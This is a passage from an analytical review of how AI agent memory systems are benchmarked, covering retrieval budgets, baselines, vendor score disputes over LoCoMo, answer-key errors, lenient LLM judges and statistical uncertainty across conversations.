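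He and colleagues address this with a measure called Retrieval Scope, which is the number of tokens that the answering model, or any model helping with the search, reads from the store, divided by the total number of tokens in the store. In the example, the chunks have a scope of 5% and the facts 1%. Raising k to 50 for the facts brings them to 5% as well. They adjusted k until each memory system's scope was at least roughly equal to that of their one-round retrieval baseline, except for systems that hold only a few very large items.

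Retrieving the same share of each store gives the model different numbers of tokens. At 5%, it reads 1,000 tokens of facts but 5,000 tokens of chunks, which a defender of the fact store could call unfair. Matching tokens would raise the opposite complaint, since 5,000 tokens is a quarter of everything the fact store holds. He et al. state that their measure is not meant to equalise token counts.

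Changing k, the number of items retrieved, could decide whether a memory system beat the baseline. Raising k from its default of 5 to 15 lifted A-Mem, a system that keeps linked notes, from 73.0% to 84.0% on LongMemEval-S with GPT-5.6 Luna. One-round retrieval scored 82.0%, so A-Mem loses by 9 points at k = 5 and wins by 2 at k = 15. HippoRAG 2, which links passages through a graph of the people and things they mention, went from 9.4 points behind to 0.6 ahead when k rose from 5 to 10 (with Qwen3.6-27B). PlugMem instead gained 12.2 points when its k fell from 30 to 15. On PersonaMem-v2, which tests knowledge of a user's preferences, these adjustments all moved scores by less than 3 points.

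Researchers disagree about what matters most within a token budget. Derehag, Calva and Ghiurau (2026) argue in *SmartSearch* that ranking does. Their system stores the raw conversation and finds candidates by matching words and names, without a language model. The search found 98.6% of the evidence, but only 22.5% remained after they cut the unranked list to fit the token budget. After adding two ranking models, they reported 93.5% on LoCoMo and 88.4% on LongMemEval-S.

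*Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) argues that the decisive step comes earlier, when the system chooses what to store. Its main experiment kept the pipeline fixed and deleted a random share of the words in every stored chunk. Accuracy fell from 43.9% with the whole text to 23.9% at the middle setting and 9.0% with a fifth of the words left. Stores of extracted facts, built the way Mem0 and A-Mem build theirs, scored about 22 points below verbatim chunks, and the official Mem0 package gave the same ordering. If this is right, better ranking can help only so much, because it can't recover details the system never stored.

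Both papers favour keeping the raw text. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026), which compares eight systems, is harder to reconcile with SmartSearch. It concludes that gathering all the evidence, which may be old and scattered, matters more than ranking one relevant memory first, and that organised stores gather it best.

The size of the retrieval budget, meaning how much retrieved text the model is given, explains part of the dispute. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for testing chat systems under common conditions, reports retrieval results on LoCoMo with the model Gemma-4-31B. MemPalace ranked a correct passage first for 25% of questions, and HippoRAG did so for only 14%. But HippoRAG had a correct passage in its top ten slightly more often (38% against 35%), and its answers were slightly better (48.0% against 46.5%). The model reads all ten items, so their order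 matters much less than which ones are included. Ranking affects which ones are included only when there are more candidates than places. Consistent with this, in a preregistered test of reranking, the gain fell as the budget grew.

### The strength of the baseline

He et al. tested eleven memory systems on three benchmarks with three answering models, for 99 scores in total. All systems shared the answering prompt, the judge and, with rare exceptions, the embedding model. The stronger of the two retrieval baselines searches once, has the answering model judge whether the results suffice, and searches again if they don't. Only 9 of the 99 scores beat this baseline, and the largest win was 3.9 points. The other baseline searches only once, and 22 scores beat it.

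The table shows how many of the eleven systems beat weaker baselines in these tests on LongMemEval-S with Qwen3.6-27B.

| Baseline | Score | Memory systems ahead of it |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search only | 68.2% | 9 |
| Full context | 68.4% | 9 |
| Embedding search only | 72.6% | 9 |
| Both searches and a reranker | 77.6% | 3 |
| Both searches, a reranker and a second round | 81.4% | 0 |

Most variants of the baseline score within a few points of the default, which He and colleagues present as evidence that it is robust. But most of the memory systems also score within a few points of the default, so whether they beat the baseline depends on which variant is used. He and colleagues call the baseline "naive", but it combines two search methods, a reranker and a model that decides whether to search again, which is much more than most memory papers mean by retrieval. In their review of the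 papers behind these systems and several other influential ones, only three reported a retrieval baseline.

The researchers compared answers question by question to see why memory systems lose to plain retrieval. Memory systems solve some questions that retrieval misses (the "memory benefit") but miss others that retrieval gets right (the "memory tax"), either because the write path dropped the evidence or because rewriting made it harder to find. Searching the raw history alongside the stored memories recovered much of the loss and raised one system, SimpleMem, from 73.6% to 82.8%, just above the strongest baseline. The researchers note that further tuning might improve individual systems and that LongMemEval suits plain retrieval.

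### Against the whole history, or no memory at all

Goel and colleagues compared four memory systems, all with GPT-5.6 Luna as the answering model and k set to 10. They used four benchmarks: LoCoMo, LongMemEval, BEAM, which has questions about conversations of up to millions of tokens, and STALE, which tests whether a system detects that its stored information is out of date.

| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | BEAM, 500,000 tokens | BEAM, 1 million tokens | STALE |
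|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.7% | 6.8% | 13.9% | 15.6% | 10.6% |
| Most recent history in the prompt | 93.8% | 51.0% | 31.4% | 29.9% | 69.8% |
| Mem0 | 81.2% | 71.0% | 47.0% | 44.9% | 48.3% |
| Letta | 74.2% | 54.6% | 43.9% | 45.9% | 36.4% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 89.4% | 71.2% | 58.7% | 59.7% | 56.5% |
| MilaMem (the team's own) | 81.6% | 73.2% | 52.6% | 57.3% | 56.2% |

Memory systems clearly beat the simple baseline on the long BEAM histories because the baseline keeps only the most recent text, up to a fixed limit. It used about 122,000 tokens per question, which covered at most a quarter of the shorter histories and an eighth of the longer ones. An agent that runs for months will eventually have a history that exceeds such a limit.

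The LongMemEval column is less secure. When He and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Luna on it, the model scored 84.0% with full context and 81.0% with HippoRAG 2. Goel and colleagues report 51.0% for the baseline and 71.2% for HippoRAG 2. The model is the same and the baselines are nominally the same kind, but the baseline scores differ by 33 points and the order of the two methods flips. Goel and colleagues switched the model's reasoning off, while He and colleagues set it to low and used only 100 questions. The judges and the handling of long histories also differ. Neither study isolates which of these differences matters. Goel and colleagues ran each configuration once and warn that other settings could reorder the leading systems.

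UniDial-EvalKit compared four memory systems with full context, using two answering models and three benchmarks. Memory came out ahead in three of the 24 comparisons, all on PersonaMem, and the largest lead was 9 points, for HippoRAG with Qwen3.6-27B. On LoCoMo, the memory systems trailed by about 19 to 34 points. The 69.05% full-context score listed for Gemma on LoCoMo seems to be an error, since it matches Gemini 3.1 Pro's score elsewhere in the paper, where Gemma's is 66.36%. Correcting it shrinks Gemma's gaps by under 3 points. A more serious limitation is that the toolkit used MiniLM embeddings wherever a system needed them and returned ten snippets. In the other studies, settings of this kind determined whether Mem0 and A-Mem beat a baseline.

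Chat suits compression because people repeat themselves. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested memory on logs of agents browsing the web, fixing software, querying databases and playing games, where a single value in a table may matter later. Qwen3-32B answered 51.8% of 2,496 questions correctly when given the full context. With the best of fifteen existing retrieval and memory systems it reached 46.1%, and with Mem0 it reached 21.0%.

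AMA-Agent, built by the team that made the benchmark, scored 57.2%. It records which actions caused which changes, and can search by keyword when the first results look insufficient. Teams often win on benchmarks they built, and the competing systems ran with their own default embedding models. But plain retrieval with the same embedding model as AMA-Agent scored 42.3%, so the embeddings alone do not explain its lead. In generated logs of increasing length, giving the model the full log stayed competitive at first but did much worse beyond 32,000 tokens, while AMA-Agent held up at 128,000.

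*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memory of earlier work helps an agent fix software. The agent, Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked through past tasks from a code repository, stored memories, and then attempted a new task from the same repository. On 133 tasks that it usually failed without memory, it solved 35.3% without memory and between 35.3% and 42.6% with memory, depending on which of five memory systems it used. Memory turned failures into successes in 10% to 13% of cases and successes into failures in 5% to 10%. The agent often applied an old solution to the wrong part of the code, or kept following it when evidence from the current task suggested a different one.

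On 50 tasks that the agent could usually solve anyway, it succeeded 94.0% of the time without memory. With memory, it averaged 94.9% when the earlier tasks were all related and about 93.4% when they included unrelated work. Chen and colleagues also tested a wider group of 29 memory systems, but only on related histories, the condition in which the original five did the least harm to solvable tasks.

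Two of their design choices protect the result from the usual inflation. They picked the 133 tasks because the agent had failed at least two of three runs on each, so its success rate in those runs was at most 33.3%. They then reran the baseline and got 35.3%. Comparing memory with the original runs would have counted at least 2 points of luck as a gain from memory. They also cut the agent off from the web. With access, it solved 93.3% of the full set of 344 tasks without memory, often by finding the published fix online, which left very little room for memory to help.

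### Tasks that need organised notes

Many questions in the standard benchmarks can be answered from a single passage, which search is good at finding. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (Shutova, Olenina et al., 2026) instead uses tasks that require combining information from many messages. In one, a system reads hundreds of messages about who paid for whom and works out who owes what. In another, it pieces together a family tree from scattered remarks. A person would keep a ledger or draw the tree, and would struggle to answer from the ten most relevant messages.

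With Gemini 3.1 Pro, verbatim retrieval averaged 6% on the 51 hardest scenarios, Mem0 averaged 30%, and Mem-agent, which keeps notes in text files, averaged 59%. On family trees and company hierarchies, Mem-agent reached 98% and retrieval scored 0%. Retrieval still did poorly when its budget was doubled to 20 passages.

This is the clearest win for memory systems in any of these studies, but Shutova and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected retrieval to fail, and retrieval still did better than the memory systems on small versions of those tasks. Their main comparison also has no full-context baseline, although the longest scenarios run to only about 500 messages, which would probably fit in Gemini's context window. It therefore remains open whether organised notes beat a strong model that can read all the messages in these tasks.

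He and colleagues found a similar split when agents reused experience from past tasks. On web tasks, distilled workflows could beat retrieving the old logs, but on tool-calling tasks, several memory methods fell behind.

### Connecting a rival system

In any comparison, the competitor's score depends on how well whoever sets it up does the job. Zep, for example, complained that Mem0's team had misconfigured its product.

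Default settings alone can greatly lower a system's score. MemOS, one of the eleven systems in He and colleagues' study, has a reranking step that by default gives every item the same score. With this default, MemOS scored 45.6% on LongMemEval-S with Qwen3.6-27B, 32 points behind one-round retrieval. With working reranking, it scored 76.6%, 1 point behind. LightMem's official script for the benchmark stores only what the user said, and including the assistant's replies raised its score from 70.6% to 78.8%.

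Standardizing a setting to make a comparison fair can put one system at a disadvantage. He et al. gave every system the same embedding model, but MemOS discards search results below a similarity threshold that its developers had set for a different model. The researchers switched this filter off. Leaving it on would have lowered MemOS's score on PersonaMem-v2 with GPT-5.6 Luna by 3.9 points, and readers could not have known that the shared embedding model was the cause.

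In *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that a limit on write size produced a score that looks exactly like the result of bad memory. They work for MemoryLake, which sells a memory system, and compared that system with Mem0 and two simpler baselines. In one part of the test, an agent answers a chain of web-research questions and then a final question that combines them. After each step, the test software writes the agent's whole log into memory. The median log had 58,217 tokens and the longest had 216,751, but Mem0's cloud service rejects any single write above 100,000. Each rejected write caused an error, and after three retries the software skipped the query. Mem0 never reached a final question and scored 0 out of 20.

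Zhan and colleagues noticed the problem and reran Mem0 with each write cut to a size that the service accepts. Mem0 then reached all 20 final questions and got 3 right, against 4 for MemoryLake and 2 for each of the other systems. The paper reports both runs and explains that neither is quite fair. The cut kept only about the first third of each log, and only Mem0's logs were cut. After the cut, Mem0 also had the best score of the four systems on the intermediate questions, so the shorter logs may have helped it in ways that would have helped the others too.

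MemoryLake's one-question lead is also within the noise. Scoring the same 20 queries twice with different output limits gave 20% and 15%, a difference of one question. MemoryLake and its baseline also used different embedding models. The company's researchers acknowledge this but did not test its effect.

Skipped questions can also drop out of the score. For the intermediate questions, the benchmark's own scoring code divides the number of correct answers by the number of questions the system answered, so a system that skips the hard ones is scored on an easier set. Verbatim retrieval scored 8.2% under that rule and 5.6% when Zhan and colleagues counted unanswered questions as wrong. They therefore report how many questions each system answered, which was 32 out of 142 for the unmodified Mem0.

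## How far do the metric, the judge and the question set move the score?

Mem0 and Zep both sell memory systems, and in 2025 they published four different LoCoMo scores for Zep: 65.99%, 84%, 75.14% and 58.44%. The 65.99% came from Mem0's paper (Chhikara et al.), which placed Zep just behind Mem0 (66.88%) and a version of Mem0 that stores facts as a graph (68.44%). Zep responded with a blog post, *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, in which it originally claimed 84%. The post now opens with a correction, in which Zep writes that it "erred in how we calculated" the score and gives 75.14% instead.

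Mem0's chief technology officer posted Mem0's figure of 58.44% on Zep's issue tracker, and accounts differ on whether that came before or after Zep's correction. Penfield's *Milla Jovovich just released an AI memory system* quotes the full title of the reply, which begins "Revisiting Zep's 84% LoCoMo Claim", so Mem0 was answering the first figure. That fits the order given by Atlan (2026), a data-management company, which is 84%, then 58.44%, then 75.14%.

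### Where the 446 adversarial questions go

Atlan reports that Mem0 accused Zep of mishandling LoCoMo's adversarial questions, the 446 whose answers are not in the conversation. Both companies say they exclude these questions. Doing so correctly means removing them from both the count of correct answers and the total number of questions. A script that removes them from only one produces a plausible-looking but meaningless percentage.

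Results for Hebb Mind, another memory system, show the effect with real counts. The percentages on its results page, *LoCoMo*, imply that it got 1,136 of the 1,540 ordinary questions right and 394 of the 446 adversarial ones. The last column of the table gives the same four calculations for Zep, using a reconstruction explained below.

| Where the adversarial group is counted | Hebb Mind | Zep, reconstructed |
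|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1,136 / 1,540 = 73.8% | 1,157 / 1,540 = 75.1% |
| Correct answers and questions | 1,530 / 1,986 = 77.0% | 1,294 / 1,986 = 65.2% |
| Correct answers only | 1,530 / 1,540 = 99.4% | 1,294 / 1,540 = 84.0% |
| Questions only | 1,136 / 1,986 = 57.2% | 1,157 / 1,986 = 58.3% |

The top two rows are both defensible. Including the group helps Hebb Mind, which is good at declining to answer, and would hurt a system that tends to invent answers. The bottom two rows are mistakes, and Hebb Mind's scores in them differ by 42 points.

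One set of answers can produce all three disputed scores. Zep's corrected score, 75.14% of 1,540 questions, is about 1,157 correct answers, and the 84% it first claimed is about 1,294, or 137 more. The 84% follows if Zep answered 137 adversarial questions correctly and the script counted those answers in the numerator but left the adversarial questions out of the denominator. Including the adversarial questions in both could not have produced 84%, because even a perfect score on all 446 would have brought the total to only 80.7%. Dividing the same 1,157 correct answers by all 1,986 questions gives 58.3%, almost exactly Mem0's figure of 58.44%.

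The arithmetic fits this reading but doesn't prove it, because another reading also fits. If Mem0 really found 900 correct answers out of 1,540, then 84% requires 394 correct answers to adversarial questions, or 88%, the rate Hebb Mind reached. But Zep's 75.14% would then require better answers as well as a corrected calculation, and Zep described its mistake as one of calculation, so the first reading seems more likely.

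The adversarial group is also easy to score wrongly even on its own, because the data has no reference answers for it. The developers of AutoMem, another memory system, withdrew what they called a "fake 100%" after finding that their scoring code had matched answers against an empty field. They got 95.74% with an LLM judge.

### Zep's complaints about its configuration

Adversarial questions don't explain the gap between Mem0's 65.99% and Zep's 75.14%, because both companies excluded them from those two scores. Zep blamed the way Mem0's team had connected its product, and made three complaints:

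- Mem0's team used a structure meant for one user talking to an assistant, and gave both speakers the user role. Zep would have seen a single person whose identity changed with every message.
- The team wrote dates into the text of the messages and did not use the field that Zep provides for them.
- The team ran Zep's searches one after another when they could have run in parallel.

The third complaint concerns only speed. When Zep ran its searches in parallel, 95% finished within 0.632 seconds, compared with 0.778 in the paper. The other two alleged faults could plausibly have lowered Zep's accuracy, particularly on questions about dates, where Zep scored 49.31% in the paper and Mem0 55.51%. But Zep reports only one combined result, so the effect of each fix is unknown. Zep also reran only its own product, so the post's claim that Zep beats Mem0 "by 10%" compares a new Zep run with the paper's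 old score for the graph version of Mem0. The 10% is a relative figure, equal to a difference of 6.7 percentage points.

Mem0 disputed the 84% in its reply. In a later comparison of the two products, Mem0 acknowledged "an active methodology dispute" and advised readers to read Zep's critique before choosing. The comparison also lists Zep's own published scores, which range from 62% to 83% depending only on how much Zep retrieves. A competitor who picks one of the lower settings can report a poor score for Zep without making any of the three mistakes.

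Other vendors have since run or reused these comparisons. Memori Labs tested Zep and Mem0 against its own system, Memori. Zep's *Agent memory built for production*, a sales page from late 2026, gives new figures for Zep and Mem0.

| Published by | Zep | Mem0 | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chhikara and colleagues (Mem0) | 65.99% | 66.88% | 72.90% |
| Memori Labs | 79.09% | 62.47% | 87.52% |
| Zep, late 2026 | 94.7% | 91.6% | not given |

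In each row, the publisher's own memory system comes first (Memori scored 81.95%). The products changed between these tests, so some of the rise is probably real. But the full-context baseline, which has no memory system to misconfigure, also rose by 14.6 points between the first test and the second. Something other than memory must have raised it, and the possible causes are the answering model, the prompt and the judge.

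Old scores also stay in use. Memvid (2025) claims 85.65% for its own system and compares it with rivals' scores copied from the Mem0 paper, including 65.99% for Zep. It notes that some vendors dispute the copied scores. Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) discloses more than most such pages. It lists 92.5% for Mem0 and 94.7% for Zep, warns that no two entries share the same models, judge and retrieval settings, and attributes most of the disagreement to the judge, the answering model and reranking.

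### Word overlap, judged answers and retrieval recall

Memory papers use three kinds of score. The oldest is word overlap, usually F1, which in its simplest form is

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the key)

In the Mem0 paper's example, the wrong answer "Alice is born in July" shares three of its five words with the key, "Alice was born in March", so its word-overlap F1 is 2 × 3 / 10 = 0.6. The correct answer "March" gets only 2 × 1 / 6 = 0.33. For this reason, some testers use the answer prompt to limit answers to five or six words, so the prompt also affects the score.

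On LoCoMo's temporal questions, the choice of metric changes how the systems compare. Chhikara and colleagues report an F1 of 30.75 for LangMem, an open-source memory library, and 14.04 for OpenAI's memory, but the judge accepted similar shares of their answers (23.43% and 21.71%). LangMem was probably writing dates in the right form but getting the dates wrong. On another group of questions, Zep is ahead of OpenAI on F1 (35.74 to 34.30) but behind it on judged answers (61.70% to 63.79%).

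A judge's verdict is closer to what users care about, but it depends on the judge's instructions. The Hebb Mind team scored one fixed set of answers twice with the same judge model. The score was 73.8% under the team's own strict instructions, which require nearly every item when the answer is a list. It was 77.9% under Mem0's current instructions, which accept one correct item from a list and dates up to 14 days off. The difference of 4.1 points is about 63 questions.

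The third kind of score, retrieval recall at k (R@k), ignores the answer and measures the share of questions for which the evidence appears among the first k items found. Benchmarks label which sessions hold the evidence, so a script can check this without a judge. Hebb Mind prefers recall for that reason and reports 95.75% at k = 10 on LoCoMo. The same system's answers were right 73.8% to 77.9% of the time.

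Accuracy can be higher than recall, although Vectorize's *MemPalace Benchmarks Debunked* states that recall is always higher. In the UniDial-EvalKit tests, HippoRAG's accuracy on LoCoMo was about 10 points higher than its recall at k = 10. A model can answer correctly by guessing, or by finding the same fact in a passage nobody labelled. Because the two scores measure different things, neither can be converted into the other.

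### MemPalace

The actress Milla Jovovich and the developer Ben Sigman released MemPalace, a free memory system, in April 2026. It is modelled on the memory palace, an ancient technique of remembering things by picturing them in the rooms of a building. It stores past conversations in "drawers", which sit in "rooms" (topics) inside "wings" (broad domains). The launch post claimed perfect scores on both LongMemEval and LoCoMo. After the first wave of criticism, the headline score became 96.6% on LongMemEval.

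Penfield reports from the code that MemPalace's LongMemEval test never produced an answer. For each question, the script made one document per session from the user's messages alone, found the five documents closest to the question, and gave full credit if any labelled session was among them. A question that needs evidence from three sessions counted as solved when one turned up. In LongMemEval's own procedure, the system writes an answer and a judge marks it. The 96.6% is still a decent search result, since five sessions picked at random from about fifty would include a given one only 10% of the time. But MemPalace listed it in its public tables in the same column as rivals' answer accuracy. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) puts the system's answer accuracy at about 67.2%.

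The palace did not contribute to the 96.6% either. Dey and Viradecha found that all drawers sit in one flat collection, and that wings and rooms are labels a search can filter on, a standard feature of such databases. The 96.6% came from plain search over verbatim text with the database's default embedding model, MiniLM, and anyone can reproduce it without installing the palace. Two advertised features lowered recall on this test. It fell to 89.4% with the rooms switched on, and to 84.2% with the project's compressed storage format, which the launch had advertised as lossless. Vectorize, which sells a rival system, emphasizes these drops, but the figures agree with Dey and Viradecha's.

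In *History, Corrections, and Public Notices* (2026), MemPalace's maintainers concede nearly all of this. They called the mixed table a category error and noted that a system can have 100% recall and 40% accuracy. They credited outside critics with finding that the scores of about 85% listed for Mem0 and Zep had no published source. They dropped the perfect LongMemEval score because the last step to 100% came from inspecting three wrong answers and writing a fix for each. The score on 450 questions not used for tuning was 98.4%. MemPalace's front page now reports recall, labeled as such, and omits rival systems.

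The perfect LoCoMo score had a different cause. The first stage of the search returned up to fifty sessions, and no LoCoMo conversation has more than 32, so it always returned the whole conversation. A language model then chose the best ten. The script checks only which sessions the system found, so wrong answers in LoCoMo's answer key don't make a perfect score impossible, although Penfield argues that they do.

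Without the extra stage, recall in the top ten on LoCoMo was 60.3%, a much weaker result than the 96.6% on LongMemEval. It is also weaker than it looks, because ten sessions drawn at random from conversations of this length would include a given session about 38% of the time.

Dey and Viradecha describe the person who filed the most detailed complaint as an independent researcher. That person's account, dial481, also hosts an audit that Penfield says it maintains, and Penfield is building its own memory product. MemPalace accepted the complaint's points, so they stand regardless of who made them.

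### Errors in the answer key and a lenient judge

That audit, *We audited LoCoMo* (Penfield Labs, 2026), is the most thorough check of the benchmark so far. Penfield Labs checked all 1,540 questions and found 99 (6.4%) with answer-key errors that affect scores. One key answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, though the speaker mentions only "this beauty" and the photo caption describes a red sports car. The model name appears only in a search phrase used to find the photo, and no memory system sees that phrase. Another key answer resolves "last Saturday" to a Sunday. In 24 cases the question credits a statement to the wrong speaker.

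Penfield Labs infers that a perfect system would score about 93.6%. Zep's 94.7% is higher, and even a system that answered all 1,441 sound questions correctly would need credit on at least 17 of the 99 faulty ones to reach it. The ceiling holds only for a strict judge, so Zep's score isn't evidence of cheating. A judge that accepts dates up to two weeks off will not penalize an answer for confusing a Saturday with a Sunday.

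To test the judge's leniency, the audit's other experiment used deliberately wrong answers. Penfield Labs wrote one for each of the 1,540 questions, keeping to the right topic but missing the specifics, and had GPT-4o-mini mark them with the settings used in published evaluations. The judge accepted 62.81% of them, but it caught about 89% of specific mistakes, such as a wrong name or date.

Penfield Labs concludes that score differences smaller than 63% cannot be interpreted. That goes too far, since it would rule out every comparison ever made on LoCoMo. Let q be the share of a system's answers that are truly right and f the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts all the right ones,

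score = q + f × (1 − q)

When two systems have the same f, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by (1 − f). With f at 0.63, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 3.7 points. In this case, a lenient judge understates a real advantage but does not create a false one.

The judge distorts the comparison when f differs between systems. Suppose two systems each answer 60% of questions correctly. One is vague when it fails, so the judge accepts 63% of its wrong answers and it scores 85%. The other makes specific mistakes, of which the judge accepts 11%, and it scores 64%. The 21-point gap comes entirely from the style of the errors. Real systems will not differ this much, but a prompt that encourages hedged answers raises f, and a store of short, general facts might too.

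The wrong answers that real systems give also seem easier to catch than Penfield's. By the formula, a system's score can't be lower than f, because a system that got every question wrong would still score f. Chhikara and colleagues used a generous judge, and their worst verbatim baseline scored 36.84%. The judge therefore accepted at most 36.84% of that baseline's wrong answers, far below Penfield's 62.81%. Penfield's figure is best read as the result of a stress test on one kind of error. To find the rate for a particular system, people have to mark a sample of its answers without knowing which system wrote them.

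The 99 key errors distort comparisons less than they seem to, because every system faces the same ones. If two equally good systems each got credit on a random 30% of them, their scores would typically differ by about 0.4 points as a result. The errors matter more if they favour one design. For instance, the 24 speaker mistakes penalise a system that tracks speakers carefully and may reward one that confuses them.

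### When the key contradicts the benchmark's own rule

A question set can also measure something other than what its label suggests. One part of MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark for agents with memory, is meant to test "selective forgetting". The system reads a numbered list of facts in which later ones contradict earlier ones, with instructions to trust the newest.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, wrote a script that uses no language model and keeps only the latest statement about each fact. They developed it on one of the benchmark's four fact lists, then ran it unchanged on the other three. It correctly answered 80.25% of all 800 questions, and 74.5% of those on the three lists it had not seen. On the longest list, it scored 88% on questions needing one fact and 36% on those needing several. The best scores in the benchmark's first published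 results for that list were 60% and 7%. The comparison isn't fair, because those systems read the list in pieces and the script read all of it, but a low score on this benchmark need not mean that a system is bad at forgetting in any interesting sense.

For 67 of the questions the script missed, the official answer depends on a fact that a later one had replaced. One list states that the capital of India is New Delhi and later that it is Grosseto, but the answer key still has New Delhi. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the whole list, matched the key on 84.7% of the questions the script could solve and 10.4% of these 67. These 67 questions make up 8% of the test and 30% of Gemini's errors, so a system can lose several points by following the instructions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp don't claim that the key is wrong in every such case, and they didn't test any memory system with a learned or structured store.

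### The answer prompt

The judge scores only the final answer, and its wording depends heavily on the prompt that tells the model how to use its memories. Papers seldom treat this prompt as part of the system, and many vendors write their own.

Hebb Mind scored 77.9% with a short, plain answer prompt and Mem0's judge instructions. Mem0 advertised 91.6% at the time, using an answer prompt that walks the model through seven steps, including checking who is being talked about and working out dates. The Hebb Mind team attributes the 13.7-point gap partly to this prompt and partly to a result that outsiders could not reproduce. The team may be right about the prompt, but it never ran its own system with Mem0's prompt, so the gap could also reflect better retrieval in Mem0.

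The cleaner test is to give the same prompt to a baseline without memory. EverMemOS, another memory system, reported 92.32% on LoCoMo, while a full-context baseline with the same answer prompt scored 92.62%. Both scores are far above the 72.90% that full context reached in the Mem0 paper, so the increase did not depend on a memory system. EverMemOS's accuracy is therefore no evidence that its memory improves answers, though the system may still be worth using if it reads far fewer tokens per question.

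A third party who ran EverMemOS got 38.38%, 54 points below the published score, and Penfield Labs lists the project among several whose published results outsiders could not reproduce. The lower score may not be the accurate one, because a rerun can itself be faulty. One user who ran Mem0's evaluation got about 20% because, according to the Hebb Mind page, the platform stamped each memory with the current date instead of the date in the data. The EverMemOS gap probably has a similar cause, which may be a mistake by the person running the test or a necessary step missing from the instructions.

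### Ten conversations, not 1,540 questions

The Mem0 paper reports scores of 66.88% ± 0.15 for Mem0 and 65.99% ± 0.16 for Zep. The margins are the spread across ten runs on the same questions, done mainly to capture the judge's inconsistency. They leave out the larger uncertainty about how the result would change with other questions and other people's conversations, so they make Mem0's 0.89-point lead look more certain than it is.

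The lead is 14 questions. If the two systems disagreed on a fifth of the 1,540 questions, which is a guess, chance would typically produce a difference of about 18 questions between equally good systems. That calculation also treats the questions as independent, which they are not, because about 154 of them are about each conversation.

Statisticians describe such dependence with the intraclass correlation ρ, which measures how much more alike two results from the same group are than two results from different groups. With m questions per group, the variance of a score grows by a factor of

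1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For LoCoMo, m is 154, so even a slight correlation matters. Published papers rarely give the data needed to estimate ρ, so the values below are only examples for a system scoring 66%.

| Correlation within a conversation | Equivalent number of independent questions | 95% margin on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,540 | ±2.4 points |
| 0.01 | about 610 | ±3.8 points |
| 0.05 | about 180 | ±7.0 points |

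Pakhomov and Nijkamp's script scored 80.25% on 800 questions based on four fact lists. The 95% interval around that score runs from 77.3% to 83.0% if the questions are treated as independent. When they resampled whole lists instead, the interval ran from 67.3% to 92.8%, more than four times as wide. They regard the second interval as only a rough indication of width because there are only four lists.

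The same approach, called a cluster bootstrap, works for LoCoMo. To compare two systems, the tester calculates the difference between their scores on each conversation. A computer then draws ten conversations at random from the ten, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It averages the differences for that draw, weighting each by its number of questions, and repeats this several thousand times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages. Each draw takes a whole conversation, so questions that succeed or fail together stay together.

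Suppose the ten conversations have the same number of questions each, and a new system's gains over its baseline in each conversation are +12, +9, +3, +2, +1, 0, 0, −1, −2 and −4 points, an average of 2. If the two systems disagree on 15% of questions, an analysis by question gives an interval from about +0.1 to +3.9, which most papers would report as a significant improvement. A bootstrap over conversations gives roughly −0.7 to +5.1, which includes zero. Two conversations supply the whole gain, and the data don't show whether an eleventh would resemble them.

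Ten conversations are also few for a bootstrap, and the intervals tend to come out too narrow. Counting how many conversations each system wins is a cruder check that avoids this problem. If two systems are equally good and no conversation ends in a tie, one of them will win at least nine of the ten about 2% of the time, and at least eight about 11% of the time. A seven-to-three split is therefore weak evidence that the leading system is better, whatever its average score.

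Both checks need results for each conversation, but most papers publish only one pooled score. MemPalace is an exception because its repository includes results for every question in its benchmarks, so anyone can regroup them.

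## Does the turn at which a system is tested change the result?

Testers have to choose when to ask the questions, as well as which judge, questions and retrieval budget to use. LoCoMo and LongMemEval fix the timing by asking every question after the last session. A team that builds its own test, or runs an agent through a chain of tasks, can ask after five turns, after forty, or after every turn.

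The choice of turn matters because the performance of competing methods changes differently as the history grows, so a result at one turn may not hold at another. A short history fits easily into the model's context window, so a full-context baseline loses nothing, while a memory system may already have dropped a detail. As the history grows, the baseline becomes slower and more expensive, and some models handle long inputs poorly. A memory system can also get worse over time, for example when its store has a size limit and starts discarding old notes.

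### An invented example

Suppose a team compares a memory system with a full-context baseline at four turns and gets these made-up results.

| | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 20 | Turn 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 92% | 88% | 74% | 55% |
| Memory system | 78% | 80% | 79% | 76% |
| Memory system's lead | −14 | −8 | +5 | +21 |

The same memory system causes a serious loss at turn 5, a smaller loss at turn 10, a modest gain at turn 20, and a very large gain at turn 40. Each result is correct for its turn, but testing only at turn 5 would suggest that memory does serious harm.

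Publishing the whole curve shows that the lines cross at around turn 16. A developer whose users rarely go past ten turns would learn to leave the memory system out. But the curve takes four tests, and the team still needs one number for its abstract.

Averaged over the four turns, the two systems score nearly the same, with 78.25% for the memory system and 77.25% for the baseline, even though they are far apart at three of the turns. The average also depends on which turns are included. If the turns were 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each system's score at turn 30 were halfway between its scores at turns 20 and 40, the memory system would lead by about 8 points. Choosing the turns in advance stops the team from picking the more flattering average, but it doesn't show that those turns are the right ones to average.

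Testing only at a final turn fixed in advance takes little compute and suits a claim about long conversations. But here it would give the memory system its largest win, and a team that knows its system does well late could announce turn 40 without thinking it had done anything wrong. The best option is probably to publish the curve across turns and choose the headline summary beforehand, giving a reason based on how people will use the system.

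### Rankings that change with time

Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, found a crossing like this with six synthetic users. A program laid out the facts of each user's life, and a language model then turned them into nine weeks of chats and emails. The systems answered questions as of weeks 3, 6 and 9.

| Memory system | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated map (notes kept within a size limit) | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
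| Graph (linked facts, no size limit) | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
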